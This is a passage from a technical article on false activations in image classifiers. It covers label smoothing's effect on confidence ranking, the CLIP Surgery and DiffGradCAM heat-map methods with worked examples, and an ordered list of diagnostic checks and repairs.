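|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 |

The gradients suggest why. Smoothing gives the logit of class c an extra downward push of α(q_c − 1/K), the smoothed gradient minus the ordinary one, where q_c is the true probability of class c for a picture. At α = 0.1 with K = 1,000 classes, this push is about 0.09 for a top answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.03 for one with a 30% chance. A wrong top answer is a false activation, because its class is absent. Label smoothing therefore does least to lower the false activations that already have the highest score.

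Much of this damage can be repaired without retraining. Xia and colleagues computed a confidence score by dividing each picture's highest logit by a measure of the overall size of its logits, which leaves the top answers unchanged. This score greatly improved rejection for smoothed classifiers and had little effect on the others.

### Heat maps that light up for absent classes

A heat map shows which parts of a picture raise a class's score. The "ship" map of a truck photograph may have bright patches on the truck or in the background. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP creates its class vectors by encoding phrases that contain the class names, so users can choose any list of classes.

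When the researchers gave CLIP an empty text, the map looked much like the stray patches in the maps for real classes. They concluded that some of the activation is common to all classes. Their method, CLIP Surgery, subtracts this common part in four steps:

1. At each position in the picture, multiply the image vector and each class's text vector entry by entry, without adding up the results.
2. Give each class a weight based on how well it matches the whole picture. The weights average 1, and likely classes count more because they tend to raise the scores of others.
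3. Multiply each class's list of products by its weight, and average the lists over the classes. This average is the common part.
4. Subtract it from every class's list, then add up the entries to get the new score.

For a simple case, give three classes equal weights. The table shows the scores at two positions in a truck photograph.

| Position | Truck | Ship | Cat | Average | After subtraction |
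|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08, 0, −0.08 |
| Background | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01, 0, −0.01 |

Before the subtraction, the "ship" map is brightest in the background. Afterwards, "ship" scores zero at both positions, and the "truck" map is clearly brightest at the wheel. But the method subtracts the same number from every class at a given position, so it doesn't change the order of the classes there and cannot correct a wrong top answer.

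CLIP Surgery also changes how the model's last layers combine information from different positions, and this change produces most of the improvement in the maps. On one dataset, the average score was originally 16.7 percentage points lower inside the objects than outside them. Changing the layers made it 31.2 points higher inside than outside, and adding the subtraction increased that difference to 34.3 points. The subtraction matters more when a classifier must find every object in a picture, because it makes scores comparable between pictures. On that task, the subtraction alone raised mean average precision, a measure of how well each class's scores rank the pictures that contain it, from 47.1% to 52.6%.

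The method needs no training, but its result depends on the list of classes. If every class on the list is a snake, the method treats scales as common to all classes and largely removes them from the maps, although they are real evidence for a snake. The final step rescales each map from 0 to 1, so even the map for a class that is absent from the image can have a bright spot. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to models that encode geographical locations.

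### Contrastive maps

Piland and colleagues start from GradCAM, a standard kind of heat map that uses the gradient of one class's logit. Their version, DiffGradCAM, uses the gradient of a difference between logits:

Δ_c = z_c − β(logits of the other classes)

β can be the mean, the maximum, or the logarithm of the average exponential. Suppose metal sides add 0.7 to "ship", 1.4 to "truck" and nothing to "cat". With the mean, their contribution to the "ship" map is 0.7 − (1.4 + 0)/2 = 0, so they don't appear on it. With the maximum, if "truck" has the highest score of the other classes, their contribution is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. GradCAM discards negative totals, so the metal sides would not appear in this case either.

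On four ImageNet networks, each with a thousand classes, the mean version's maps differed from ordinary GradCAM's by a mean squared error below 0.001, so this version cannot remove much of the heat that GradCAM shows for absent classes. The other two versions differed more, by about 0.09 and 0.07 for a ResNet-50. Piland and colleagues consider closeness to GradCAM desirable and do not test whether the differences come from removing false activations.

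The mean version of DiffGradCAM resists manipulation better than GradCAM. The researchers trained networks to keep giving the same answers while their heat maps pointed to the edges of the picture. For a ResNet-50, this training changed the GradCAM maps by a mean squared error of 0.23 and the mean DiffGradCAM maps by 0.06. Subtracting other logits cancels any leak that every class receives, so it no longer distorts the map. Both methods take about 50 milliseconds per map, and neither changes the classifier's scores.

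### An order of checks

Someone who suspects false activations in a trained classifier can start with checks that need only its outputs:

1. Look at the pictures with the highest scores for the wrong class. Some may contain the object although the label leaves it out, and others may share a background such as water.
2. Average the logit of every class over the pictures of each true class. For a softmax classifier, first subtract each picture's mean logit. A class that scores high on everything may simply have a large bias, while one that scores high on a few other classes is more likely to share features or overlap with them.
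3. Measure the harm where it matters, whether in top answers, false detections at a threshold, or counts. Find out whether training used label smoothing, since the ranking by confidence may then need correcting.
4. Compare the cosines between class vectors with 1/√m, and check whether they predict the averages from the second step. If they don't, look at the features instead.
5. Cover the suspected feature in many pictures, and cover an equally large area elsewhere as a control. If the wrong score falls only in the first case, remove the connection and measure the loss over the whole test set. Keep the connection if the loss rises.
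6. Try pictures that belong to none of the classes, and compare DICE and ReAct with the plain energy score on them before adopting either.
7. Start repairs at the output. Adjust biases and thresholds first, then try matrix scaling with suitable penalties, since temperature scaling cannot change the order of the classes. If that isn't enough, keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new final layer, with sigmoids or with sparse weights. Retraining a wider network is the most expensive option.

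These checks are easiest to apply to image classifiers, which also provide the evidence for most of the remedies. There is little direct evidence that overlap penalties or sparsemax at the output reduce false activations in current large language models without making the generated text worse. The tests of SoLU used small image classifiers and language models from 2022, and the routing experiments with sparsemax and entmax used models with at most 300 million parameters. Wider language models have smaller overlaps and lower loss, but they usually differ in depth too. The two heat-map methods come from work on image models, and the largest version of CLIP that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-L/14.
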